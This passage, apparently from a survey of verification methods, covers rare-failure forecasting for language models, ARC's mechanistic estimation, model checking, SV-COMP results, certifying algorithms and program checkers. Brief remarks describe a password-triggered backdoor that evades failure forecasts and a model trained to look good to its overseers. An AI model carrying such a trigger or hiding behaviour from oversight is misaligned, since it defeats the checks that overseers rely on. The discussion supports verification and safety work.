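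The bound is also of little use for state spaces with known structure, such as the network's, where the manager needed only four tests. Nayebi accepts this, writing that the resources needed can grow exponentially when protocols cannot use structure or restrict the state space. He calls alignment tractable in principle if designers limit the objectives and use the structure of the task.

He advises giving up uniform coverage and concentrating on "safety-critical slices" of the state space, partly through adversarial sampling, with a separate ε and δ for each slice. Suppose a slice contains a thousandth of all cases and the method fails in 1% of that slice. Finding a failure with 95% probability takes about 300,000 draws from the whole space but about 300 from the slice.

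The reduction in tests depends on knowing where failures are likely. The network manager might test only the links at the head office and the data centre. If five links end at each site, she has only 20 triples to try, but she will miss a three-link bottleneck halfway between the sites.

### Accepting "close to correct"

Property testing checks a large object by examining a few parts of it, but gives a weaker guarantee than checking the whole object. The verifier must be likely to accept an object that has the desired property and likely to reject one that is far from having it, meaning that at least a fraction ε of its values would have to change to give it the property. The verifier may accept or reject anything in between.

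A sealed box has 60 switches and a lamp that should be green exactly when an odd number of the switches in a secret group are on. The verifier doesn't know which switches are in the group, so it can't tell whether any single result is right, but it can still test the box as follows.

1. Pick two settings, x and y, at random.
2. Form a third setting, z, in which a switch is on if it is on in exactly one of x and y.
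3. Check that the lamp is green at z exactly when it is green at exactly one of x and y.

A correct box always passes, whichever switches are in the group. If a box disagrees with every rule of this kind on at least a fraction ε of the settings, each round exposes it with probability at least ε, so about 3/ε rounds give 95% confidence. For ε = 1%, that is about 300 rounds, or 900 settings, whether the box has 60 switches or 6,000. Ordinary sampling would require the right answer for each setting, which the verifier doesn't have.

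A box with a single wrong setting will still almost always pass. This is acceptable for some computations, because a caller can use a program that is right on most inputs to get the right answer on any input, which is called self-correction. Sampling is less useful for the network, where one link is 1.7% of the layout, so a property tester with ε = 2% could accept a layout that is one misplaced link away from meeting the contract.

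### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass/fail test doesn't show how close a passing case came to failing. Language models allow a finer measurement because the same query can produce different outputs, each with some probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast failures that did not occur in its tests. It measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

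Jones and colleagues track how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. They assume that, far enough into the tail, the negative logarithm of this probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-8, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^-6, the negative logarithm has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The forecast is then 10^-4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 10^-3.4 for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. They justify the trend with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, in which the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. They assume the Gumbel shape.

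Jones and colleagues tested this method on machine-written queries asking for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler model fitted to all the scores. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they give developers false reassurance. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. In contrast, 900 pass-or-fail trials without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above one in 300.

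The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses. They also assume that the rarest failures continue the trend of the less rare ones. A model that misbehaves only when a query contains a certain password breaks this last assumption, because ordinary queries produce no near misses to extrapolate from. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to reliability models. Experiments can show that a reliability model fits where failures are common enough to observe, but it may still be wrong where failures are rarer.

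### Estimating failure rates from a model's structure

A verifier who can read a network's weights can try to calculate a failure rate without running any cases. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of many independent inputs that each follow a bell curve. The sum also follows a bell curve, and the verifier can work out its spread from the weights. With one line of arithmetic and a standard table, the verifier can then find that the sum has about a one in 3.5 million chance of landing more than five standard deviations above its mean. A verifier who relied on random sampling would need about ten million draws for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once.

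The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, is trying to extend such calculations to whole networks. This is difficult because each layer also applies a non-linear function, after which the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that tracks the means, the covariances and a series of higher-order terms that measure the departure from a bell curve. The algorithm updates these layer by layer until it reaches the output, without running any input through the network.

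They tested it on networks with random weights. With 256 units per layer, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most terms did worse than sampling. They also proved that the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width when the depth is fixed and the error is small enough, but the proof covers only polynomial activation functions.

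The results for rare events are more relevant to verification. Wu and colleagues added a threshold at the end of the network, so that its average output became the probability of crossing the threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same amount of computation, sampling would produce no such event 99 times out of 100, leaving nothing to base an estimate on.

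These results assume random weights and inputs drawn from a known bell curve. The accuracy guarantee is an average over random networks, so it doesn't cover every individual network, and certainly not one built to mislead the estimator. Wu and colleagues found that training a small network with their estimates was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, and they suggest this may be because training makes weights less random.

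*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, describes the larger plan. Developers would watch a model during training, record the structure it acquires, use that record to better estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate. They would not need any examples of catastrophic failure. The plan's underlying rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

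The post illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. If 530 out of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers do, a sampler estimates 53%. A mechanistic estimator (ARC's term for one that follows the rule) starts from a general argument that the share should be about half. It then corrects only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, so its estimate stays within a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point of 50%. If the general argument is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, and someone has to find and supply the missing structure.

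ARC would still use samples to learn which inputs a model will receive. The post justifies this exception by arguing that training may have shaped the model to look good to its overseers, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way.

Reading the finished weights may not be enough to find the structure. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no polynomial-time observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, the verifier would learn no more from its weights than from running it, so the plan starts by watching the network train. The author says that many of ARC's ideas about finding structure are still half-baked. He says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and feeding it into an estimator, and that "continued failure will be a huge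 red flag".

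## Shrinking the state space

The network manager could replace 34,220 tests with four because she knew that switching off more links never restores a connection. A verifier with a description of the system can look for such regularities and use them to cover every state without visiting each one. The general problem is still PSPACE-hard, so every such technique fails on some systems.

### Model checking

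In model checking, a program takes a model of a system and a formula describing what the system should do, and determines whether the formula is true in the model. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga write in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* that Clarke, Emerson, Queille and Sifakis pioneered the method in the 1980s, and that it proved especially suitable for hardware designs.

The model is a graph with a point for each state and an arrow from each state to every state that can follow it. The formula is written in a temporal logic, which can express claims about paths through the graph. A maintenance task becomes "on every path, the state is never bad", and an achievement task becomes "every path eventually reaches a goal state".

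In an example from Bulling and colleagues, two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a track with three positions. At each step the carriage moves one way, moves the other way or stays where it is, depending on which robot pushes harder. The carriage can reach position 1 from position 0, but it may never do so, because the robots may push equally hard forever. The path on which the carriage stays at position 0 is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every path reaches position 1. When a model checker rejects a claim about every path, it can usually return a counterexample.

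The check is fast if the model is small. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* gives the time for the logic CTL as proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. The obstacle is again the exponential number of states, called the state explosion problem.

### Storing sets of states as diagrams

Suppose the contractor uses 30 intermediate sites, each with one link to the head office and one to the data centre. The head office and the data centre are connected if at least one site has both its links up. One sentence is enough to describe all the states that fail this condition, about 2 × 10^14 of the 2^60.

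Symbolic model checking stores such descriptions instead of lists of states. It commonly uses binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about the variables. The questions come in a fixed order, and the program stores identical parts of the chart only once. For this layout, the chart covers every state with sixty questions, starting with the two links at the first site. If both are up, the answer is "connected". If either is down, the next question is about the second site, whichever link was down.

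The order of the questions affects how many the chart needs. If the questions about all 30 head-office links came first, the chart would have to record which of those links were up before reaching the others. It would then need about 2.1 billion questions to describe the same layout.

Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) showed in *Symbolic Model Checking* how to run a whole model check on these diagrams, for example to find out whether a system can enter a bad state.

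1. It builds a diagram of the starting states.
2. It builds a second diagram that relates each state to its possible successors, using two copies of every variable, one for before the step and one for after.
3. It combines the two diagrams to find all the states one step further on, and adds them to the set.
4. It repeats this until the set stops growing, then checks whether the set includes a bad state.

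For a given order of questions, each set has exactly one diagram in its most compact form, so the program can immediately detect when the set has stopped growing. If the network's links fail one at a time, three rounds produce the 36,051 states that the contract covers. A diagram of at most 240 questions describes these states, because it only has to count up to three failures across the 60 links. Intersecting it with the diagram of disconnected states gives the empty set, so the layout meets the contract.

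Burch and colleagues tested the method on simple processor pipelines, which read two numbers from registers, combine them and write back the result. The largest had 12-bit registers and about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. The diagram of possible steps grew only in proportion to the number of bits. For an 8-bit version, the diagram had 42,000 nodes and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

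The growth was slow because little information passes between bit positions. When a circuit adds two numbers, each position needs only the carry from the previous one and a few control signals. In multiplication, the information that must pass between positions grows with the length of the numbers, and no order of questions keeps the diagram small. Burch and colleagues warned that a pipeline with a multiply instruction would quickly become unmanageable. Later versions of the technique handled systems with more than 10^120 states, but Clarke and colleagues still call the performance of symbolic methods "highly unpredictable".

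### Searching for a failure within k steps

Bounded model checking looks only for runs that fail within k steps. It uses a logical formula with k + 1 copies of the state variables, one for each moment. The formula is true when the first copy is a starting state, each later copy can follow the one before it, and at least one copy is a bad state. For a system with 60 variables and a limit of ten steps, the formula needs 660 variables, plus some extra ones to encode the rules.

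The verifier gives this formula to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Any values the solver finds describe a failing run that anyone can replay. If the solver determines that none exist, no run fails within k steps.

The problem is still NP-complete, but the solver rarely tries every assignment. When its choices lead to a contradiction, it identifies the ones that caused it and never tries that combination again. In a formula with 660 variables, ruling out one combination of values for five variables eliminates 1/32 of all assignments. The technique therefore works best when only a few choices cause each contradiction and the contradictions appear early.

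Bounded model checking examines only the first k steps, so it misses any later failure. Suppose a 60-bit counter starts at zero, goes up by one at each step, and fails only when every bit is 1. The failure comes after 2^60 − 1 steps, and no verifier could write down a formula covering that many. Three steps are enough for the network, because the contract covers only three failures.

Induction can sometimes extend the result to runs of any length. If the starting state is good, and every step from a good state leads to a good state, the system never enters a bad one. The solver can check both conditions with short formulas. However, the second condition covers all good states, including those the system never reaches. Suppose the counter returns to zero after 1,000. The system is safe, but the check fails because the state just below the bad one is good and leads to it. Someone has to supply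 the stronger claim that the counter never exceeds 1,000, which passes. A common extension, k-induction, assumes k good states in a row instead of one, but for this counter k would have to be nearly 2^60.

### Merging states and splitting them again

Abstraction puts states into groups and treats each group as a single state in a smaller model. The smaller model has an arrow from one group to another if any state in the first can step to any state in the second. Every run of the real system therefore has a counterpart in the smaller model. If a claim about all runs holds in the smaller model, it also holds in the real system, provided that no group contains states that the claim distinguishes between.

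A claim can fail in the small model and still hold in the real system. In an example from Clarke and colleagues, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, and the claim is that it always returns to red. If the verifier merges green and yellow into "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself. The small model then has a run that stays at "go" forever, which is called a spurious counterexample because the real light has no such run.

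Clarke and colleagues use spurious counterexamples to improve the grouping, in a loop that runs without human help.

1. The program groups states that agree on every condition mentioned in the specification or used to control the system's behaviour.
2. It checks the small model. If the claim holds, the real system is correct and the program stops.
3. If the check finds a counterexample, the program follows it in the real system, keeping the set of real states that match it so far. If the set never becomes empty, the failure is real and the program reports it.
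4. If the set becomes empty, the program goes back to the last group it reached. Some members match the run up to that point but have no step onwards, while others have the step but don't match the run. The program splits the group to separate them and returns to step 2.

The best way to split a group leaves the fewest groups, but finding it is NP-hard, so the program uses a split it can find quickly. Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, or one-bit memory cells, which two other model checkers had failed to verify. Their program simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, needed only three rounds of splitting, and helped them find a subtle error.

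The technique depends on most details being irrelevant to the claim. In a finite system the refinement loop always ends, but it may first split the groups back into single states. If a program has unbounded numbers, the loop may never end. Suppose a program raises x and y together any number of times, then lowers both until x is zero, and the claim is that y is then also zero. A refinement that only separates particular values can rule out a failure after one increase, then after two, then after three. The fact that x always equals y would prove the claim for any number of increases, but the loop may never produce it.

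In some systems, a checker can also merge runs. If two actions have the same result in either order, the checker needs to follow only one order. Three given links can fail in six orders, so this reduces the 205,320 sequences of three failures in the network to 34,220. Burch and colleagues note that the saving disappears in circuits where all the parts move at the same time.

### Clustering states that an agent cannot tell apart

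When the system is an agent following a policy, the policy determines which details can be dropped. In *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*, Saribatur and Eiter cluster states that the agent cannot distinguish, or that differ only in ways that don't affect its policy's decisions.

The example is a robot looking for a missing person on a grid with obstacles. It can see only along its own row and column, and its policy is to keep moving to the farthest visible point it can reach until it sees the person. Arrangements that look the same from the starting corner belong to one cluster, whatever the hidden cells contain. On a three-by-three grid, the robot goes to the far end of the first column. It finds the person in one arrangement, but in another it returns to its starting corner and repeats the trip forever, so the policy doesn't always work.

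Saribatur and Eiter put a stricter condition on the steps between clusters to avoid spurious failures instead of repairing them afterwards. A clustering is proper if, whenever one cluster leads to another, every state in the second has a predecessor in the first. If a verifier then finds a failing run through the clusters, it can trace a real run back from any state in the last cluster to a starting state, provided that the first cluster contains only starting states. Checking whether a clustering is proper can be computationally hard, since the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

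The robot's search becomes harder if the person can move, because a cell that was empty a moment ago may now be occupied. Saribatur, Baral and Eiter handle this in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments* by giving each cluster a second part that records what the agent could infer from earlier observations if it knew whether anything had moved. They also use a weaker standard of success. A policy k-maintains a goal if, from any state that can arise, it reaches the goal within k steps whenever the environment does not interfere for that long. In a small supermarket, their policy finds a customer who stands still for nine steps.

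If the policy passes this check on the clusters, it provably also passes on the original states. The converse holds when the clustering is proper. But clustering alone leaves the check PSPACE-complete in the worst case. The check becomes substantially easier if the number of clusters is proportional to the logarithm of the number of states, so that 2^60 states shrink to a small multiple of 60 clusters, but few policies ignore enough information about the state to allow this.

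### Checking the parts separately

Compositional reasoning checks each part of a system against assumptions about its neighbours, then checks that the neighbours satisfy them. Suppose a system has three modules, each with 20 two-valued variables. Checking the modules one at a time involves 3 × 2^20 states, or about 3.1 million, while checking them together involves 2^60, or about 1.15 × 10^18. At a billion states a second, the separate checks take three milliseconds and the combined check takes 36.5 years. This reduction is valid only if the modules interact solely through interfaces that the verifier has checked.

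Clarke and colleagues describe a traffic light and a car that must never be driving while the light is red. At each step the car looks at the light, and it drives at the next step only if it saw green. This is safe if the light never changes directly from green to red, so the verifier can check the car under that assumption and then check separately that the light satisfies it. Without the yellow light, the system would be unsafe even though the car's rule was the same. If the verifier simplifies the parts too early, by merging green and yellow before it combines the light and the car, the car appears to drive while the light is red.

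Modules can also depend on each other in a circle, each behaving well only if the other does. Each module can then be checked by assuming that the other behaves well. For claims that something bad never happens, this is sound if each module's behaviour at one step depends only on the other's behaviour at earlier steps, because neither can be the first to fail. It isn't sound for claims that something good eventually happens. For example, two people who each promise to speak after the other has spoken can both keep their promises by staying silent forever.

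The network is an example of how large an interface can become. Suppose it consists of three regions with 20 links each, and each region has four border sites, counting the head office and the data centre as border sites where they occur. A region affects the rest of the network only through which of its border sites it joins together. Four sites can form 15 different patterns of connected groups. The verifier goes through each region's 2^20 states and records the fewest failures that produce each pattern. It then checks at most 15^3, or 3,375, combinations. With ten border sites per region, there are 115,975 patterns and up to 1.6 × 10^15 combinations, which removes most of the saving.

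In other systems nobody can state the interface. Two programs may appear to communicate only through messages, while one occasionally overwrites the other's memory by mistake. Checks that assumed they exchange only messages then prove nothing about the combined system. A verifier has to rule out such hidden channels before it can treat the parts separately, and if nobody can describe a component's behaviour, there may be no useful assumption to check.

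### What current tools can do

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) roughly measures how well these techniques work on real code. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, report that the latest edition ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 C tasks. Each task consists of a program and a property to check, such as never using memory incorrectly. Some tasks come from Linux device drivers and other working software. The competition has traditionally allowed each verifier 15 minutes of processor time per task.

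A correct proof earns two points, finding a real failure earns one, and a wrong answer loses many. SV-COMP (2026) gives the following scores for the winners in four of the main categories.

| Category | Tasks | Winner's points | Maximum | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reaching an error | 14,375 | 12,866 | 23,331 | 55% |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | 4,738 | 6,529 | 73% |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | 4,630 | 5,656 | 82% |
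| No integer overflow | 8,218 | 11,049 | 13,281 | 83% |

The organisers rescale these totals to keep large groups of tasks from dominating, so the percentages are not exact shares of tasks solved. Scores for single groups are easier to interpret and vary widely. The best tool earned full marks on 597 tasks about product lines, which are families of programs that share most of their code. On 1,224 tasks derived from hardware designs, the highest score was 450 out of 1,951. If that tool made no mistakes, it solved between 225 and 450 of the tasks, or 18% to 37%. Contributors choose the tasks, so none of these figures is an estimate of the share of all software a verifier could handle.

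One group contains 6,789 programs that are all correct, so a verifier earns points only by proving that no run fails. CBMC, a bounded model checker, scored 346 out of 13,578, while ESBMC-kind, which adds k-induction, scored 8,718. One would expect a method that stops at step k to score lower, but the two tools also differ in other ways, and no team maintained CBMC's entry.

Finding failures is a separate skill. In a sister competition, Test-Comp (2026), tools had to generate an input that triggers an error in a program. The best tool earned 1,486 of 1,895 points, at one point per task, a success rate of about 78%.

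Verifiers also make mistakes. Masaryk University's *Verification Witnesses, SV-COMP, and Test-Comp* reports that only six of the 72 verifiers that entered the overall category of SV-COMP, a software verification competition, between 2018 and 2023 gave no invalid results. In 2024, two of 17 gave none. For many tasks, the competition therefore also asks for a witness, a file that describes the failing run or the main facts behind the proof. In 2026, separate programs analysed 229,118 of these witnesses for C programs.

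## Certificates and result checkers

The witness files that SV-COMP collects are certificates, extra information that comes with an answer and makes it quick to check. A verifier with a good certificate doesn't have to trust the program that produced the answer or know how it works. Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short certificate, such as an assignment that makes a logical formula true.

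A solver that reports that no satisfying assignment exists can't show an assignment as evidence. It needs some other form of evidence, and for many problems it is far from obvious what that should be.

### Programs that prove their answers

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) argues that programs for complex tasks should supply evidence with every answer. A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y and a certificate w. A separate and much simpler program, the checker, reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x.

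Their introductory example is whether every site in a network can be coloured red or green so that each link joins a red site to a green one. An ordinary program answers yes or no. A certifying program returns either the colouring or a closed loop with an odd number of links, which rules out a colouring because the colours would have to alternate around the loop. For a connected network, the program works as follows.

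1. It colours one site red.
2. It spreads outwards, giving each uncoloured neighbour the opposite colour and recording which site that colour came from.
3. It looks at every link. If the two ends always differ, it returns the colouring.
4. If a link joins two sites of the same colour, it traces both back until the trails meet. The trails and the link form an odd loop.

The user needs to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but not why every network without a colouring contains such a loop. McConnell and colleagues require that the certificate is easy to check and that it is easy to see why it proves the answer. A full record of the program's computation would fail the second requirement, because a verifier could replay it step by step but would still have to know that the program was correct.

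Mehlhorn and Näher adopted this approach after finding a bug in LEDA, their library of graph and geometry algorithms. The library's test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing links gave the wrong answer for some graphs. The corrected test has about 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. Another LEDA program, which pairs up as many sites as possible, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Short checkers are easier to get right, and formal verification may be feasible for them even when it isn't for the main program. Certificates also make testing easier, because a tester can use any input, not only inputs with known answers.

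The checker must compare the output with the original input. A sorting program that returned "1, 2, 3" every time would pass a checker that looked only at the order. A certificate may also depend on an assumption about the input. If a sorted list of a billion numbers doesn't contain 40, two neighbouring entries, such as 37 and 45, prove it. But they don't prove it if the list is out of order, and confirming the order would mean reading the whole list.

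A certificate shows that one answer is right. The program that produced the answer may still fail on the next input, although the checker would then reject its output. Checking a certificate is therefore an outcome check on the program. But the answer can itself be a claim about a huge number of cases, as it is for the network.

### Four paths through the network

Suppose the contractor gives the manager a list of four paths from the head office to the data centre, no two of which share a link. Each failed link can break at most one of these paths, so three failures leave at least one intact. This covers all 36,051 failure sets in the contract, and the manager doesn't have to look at any of them. She only has to confirm that

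- every link on the list is in the wiring plan,
- each path runs from the head office to the data centre without a gap, and
- no link appears twice.

She reads at most 60 links. In the layout with 30 intermediate sites, each linked once to the head office and once to the data centre, four paths use only eight links. If the contractor lists all 30 paths, the same check proves that the layout survives any 29 link failures, which can occur in about 1.1 × 10^17 combinations.

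Menger's theorem guarantees that every sound layout has such a certificate. According to the theorem, the largest number of paths that can connect two sites without sharing a link equals the smallest number of links whose failure separates the sites. If no three links can separate them, four such paths must exist. If the layout is unsound, the contractor or a critic can name three or fewer links that separate the sites, and the manager can cross those links off the plan and check that no path remains. She can check either certificate without the theorem, which only guarantees that one of the two always exists.

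The contractor can find the paths quickly by adding them one at a time. Each new search may run backwards along a link that an earlier path uses. The two uses cancel out, and the remaining pieces form two new paths. If a search fails to find another path after k paths, exactly k links lead from the sites it reached to the rest of the network, and those k links are the bottleneck. Each search needs to look at each link at most once in each direction.

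McConnell and colleagues place this among the many certificates that come from duality, which pairs a maximisation problem with a minimisation problem. Any set of links that separates the two sites must include a link from every path on the list, so it has at least as many links as there are paths. When the two numbers are equal, the paths and the separating set prove each other optimal.

The certificate also helps a manager who has never seen the plan. Her earlier test left one of four groups of links on at a time, but the groups were arbitrary, so a sound layout could fail. The contractor can give her groups that each contain one of the four paths. If the message then gets through each time, every group contains a complete path and the layout meets the contract. Every sound layout has a grouping that passes, and no unsound layout does, so a dishonest contractor can't invent one. The test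 also uses the installed cables, whereas a certificate based on the plan can't show that a cable on the plan was ever laid.

### Checking a product with random numbers

A verifier can check some answers quickly without a certificate. Suppose a program outputs a matrix C as the product of A and B, each a 1,000 × 1,000 table of numbers. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries, or a billion in total. In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published a test that needs far fewer.

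1. Pick a column r of 1,000 entries at random, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r and compare the two columns.

If C is the product, the columns are always equal. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes a million multiplications, so each round takes about three million and 20 rounds take about 60 million.

A wrong C fails each round with probability at least 1/2. Let D be the difference AB − C, and suppose its entry in row i and column j is not zero. The two columns agree only if Dr is zero, which requires row i of D times r to be zero. Fix every entry of r except the j-th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the product by D_ij, which is not zero, so at most one of the two choices gives zero. McConnell and colleagues give this proof for arithmetic with only 0 and 1, but it also works for ordinary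 numbers. A wrong C passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 2^-20, or about one in a million.

For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If a program returns a matrix C with 51 instead of 50, the column r = (1, 1) exposes the error, because A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94). The check misses the error only when r ends in 0, which multiplies the error by zero. This is true of two of the four possible columns of 0s and 1s.

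Spot-checking individual entries would be far less effective, because the same 60 million multiplications would recompute only 60,000 entries and have a 6% chance of finding a single wrong one. Freivalds' test does better because every entry of C contributes to the comparison. Its error bound also holds for any wrong matrix, including one designed to pass, provided that the verifier picks r after the program has returned C. A program that had access to the 20 columns in advance could produce errors that cancel out. The bound assumes exact arithmetic, so a verifier working with rounded numbers has to allow for small differences.

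Multiplication of whole numbers has a much older check, which McConnell and colleagues trace back to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. Casting out nines adds up the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit is left, which amounts to comparing remainders after division by 9. It accepts 12 × 34 = 408, but it would also accept 480 as the answer, because swapping digits changes a number by a multiple of 9. Dividing by a randomly chosen prime instead avoids this systematic error. For numbers of up to 1,024 bits, including the product, choosing among the primes below 2^53 keeps the chance of missing a wrong answer below one in a million.

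### Questioning a program about its own answer

Freivalds' test uses a simple property of multiplication that lets the verifier compute both sides of an equation itself. For harder problems, the verifier may have to run the program on further inputs and check whether the outputs are consistent. Blum and Kannan developed a theory of such program checkers.

Let f be the function that a program P is supposed to compute, and let x be the input whose answer the user wants to check. A checker for f is a randomised procedure that runs in expected polynomial time and uses P as a black box. It must satisfy two conditions.

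- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P's answer on x with high probability.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability.

If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject, because it may rely on one of P's wrong answers. A rejection therefore shows that P has a bug, but not necessarily that P(x) is wrong.

Their checker for graph isomorphism is an example. Two networks are isomorphic if they have the same wiring and differ only in the names of their sites. The sites of two 60-site networks can be matched up in 60!, or about 8 × 10^81, ways. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that decides in every case whether one of these matchings preserves the wiring.

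Suppose P claims that networks G and H are isomorphic. The checker uses P to construct a matching.

1. It marks the first site of G by attaching a distinctive cluster of extra sites.
2. It attaches an identical cluster to each site of H in turn, and asks P each time whether the two marked networks are isomorphic.
3. When P says yes, the checker keeps both marks and goes on to the next site of G, using a different cluster.
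4. When it has matched every site, it confirms directly that the matching preserves all the links.

With 60 sites, this takes at most 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 queries. If P rejects every candidate for some site, that contradicts its earlier answer, so the checker rejects. If the checker reaches the last step and the matching works, the matching is a complete certificate.

No such certificate is available if P outputs that G and H are not isomorphic, since nobody has found a kind of short proof that works for every such pair. The checker instead picks G or H with equal probability, randomly renames the sites of the chosen network and calls the result K. It then runs P on G and K to test whether they are isomorphic. If P's original answer was right, a correct program will always answer yes when K came from G and no when K came from H.

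If G and H are isomorphic, a random renaming of G has the same distribution as a random renaming of H. K then contains no information about the coin, so P's answer matches the coin with probability 1/2 whatever P does. A wrong claim therefore passes 20 tosses with probability 2^-20. This holds even if P is designed to deceive the checker or has unlimited computing power, which makes the test a starting point for interactive proofs.

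The verifier knows that renaming sites never changes whether two networks are isomorphic, so the adversary argument about the sealed box doesn't apply here. The verifier can rename sites to disguise a question whose answer it knows, and use this to check one of P's answers without establishing that P is right on any other input.

McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan assume a checker contains no mistakes, yet let it be arbitrarily complicated as long as it runs in polynomial time. McConnell and colleagues instead have the program output more information so that the checker can be simple. This is safer when the programmer can change the program, but Blum and Kannan's method also works on an existing program that returns only yes or no.

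### Correcting a program that is usually right

When a checker rejects an answer, the user still needs a correct one. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed self-correction, which can supply it for some functions if the program's faults are rare. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes their method as a tester paired with a corrector. The tester determines whether the program is good enough to correct, and the corrector then produces the answers.

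Suppose a program P correctly computes a linear function f, which satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), on all but a small share of inputs. To find f(x), the caller picks a random r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). If both values are right, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x).

For example, suppose P should multiply by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101, but gives 0 instead of 70 when x is 10. With r = 30, the caller subtracts P(30), which is 8, from P(40), which is 78, and gets the correct answer, 70. Of the 101 possible values of r, only 0 and 10 make the caller use P(10). The caller repeats the calculation with several values of r and takes the majority result.

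If P is wrong on a fraction e of inputs, each calculation fails with probability at most 2e, because r and x + r are each uniformly random, although they are related. If e is 1%, each result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the majority of 11 results is wrong less than once in 30 million. The bound is the same for every x, including inputs on which P always fails.

We can apply this to the sealed box whose lamp should follow an odd-or-even rule for a secret group of switches. The 900-reading test already gives 95% confidence that the box is within 1% of some rule of this kind. Two readings per round instead of three would not be enough because, as Moshkovitz (2016) points out in *Linearity Testing*, a function can be far from linear even though any two of its values fit some linear function.

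A box built around the wrong group of switches also passes the test, so passing doesn't show that the box follows the intended rule. But the results with one switch on at a time determine the whole rule, so a verifier who knows the intended group can check those 60 corrected answers against it, using 22 readings for each. The test and these checks take 2,220 readings in total and provide evidence that the corrected answers will be reliable at all 2^60 settings.

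This is consistent with the adversary argument, because the box may still have a wrong setting that no feasible number of readings would find. Correction makes that fault harmless, since the caller never depends on the reading at any particular setting. Even someone who planted the fault at the most important setting would gain nothing, as long as the box doesn't change after the test and its faults remain rare among random settings.

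The caller can correct a matrix multiplication program P in a similar way, at least in arithmetic with a finite set of numbers. The caller picks random matrices R and S, splits A into R and A − R and B into S and B − S, uses P to compute the four products of their parts, and adds them up. Each product involves a uniformly random pair of matrices, so if P is wrong on 1% of pairs, all four products are right at least 96% of the time. The caller can check the sum with Freivalds' test and try again if it fails, so this method doesn't need a majority vote.

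Correction requires a rule that recovers f(x) from the values of f at random inputs, and nobody knows such a rule for most programs in everyday use. If the value of f at one input gives no information about its values at others, P's output on x may be the only available evidence about f(x), and the caller has no way to correct it if it is wrong.

### Claims with no short certificate

The network has short certificates for both sound and unsound layouts. McConnell and colleagues show that any yes-or-no problem is in both NP and coNP if every answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a checker can verify in polynomial time. If a coNP-complete problem had such certificates, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

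Because the general method check is coNP-complete, no system of certificates can provide a short proof for every agent that succeeds on all its runs unless NP equals coNP. The same limit applies to giving a short proof for every network that has no round trip visiting each site exactly once, although some cases are easy to prove, such as when a site has only one working link. The connection contract is an exception because Menger's theorem provides short proofs for it, but a small change to the specification can remove that advantage.

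McConnell and colleagues don't restrict certificates to polynomial length. They prove that any deterministic program that accepts all inputs can be made certifying with only a constant-factor slowdown, given a formal proof that the program is correct. The certificate consists of the program, the proof and a record of the run. They admit that this is impractical, since certifying algorithms are most useful when nobody has such a proof. Some tasks can't be certified at all, such as running a given program and returning its output, where the program is assumed to halt. If the program ran forever, a certifying algorithm for this task would still have to finish and prove that the input violated this assumption, which would solve the halting problem.

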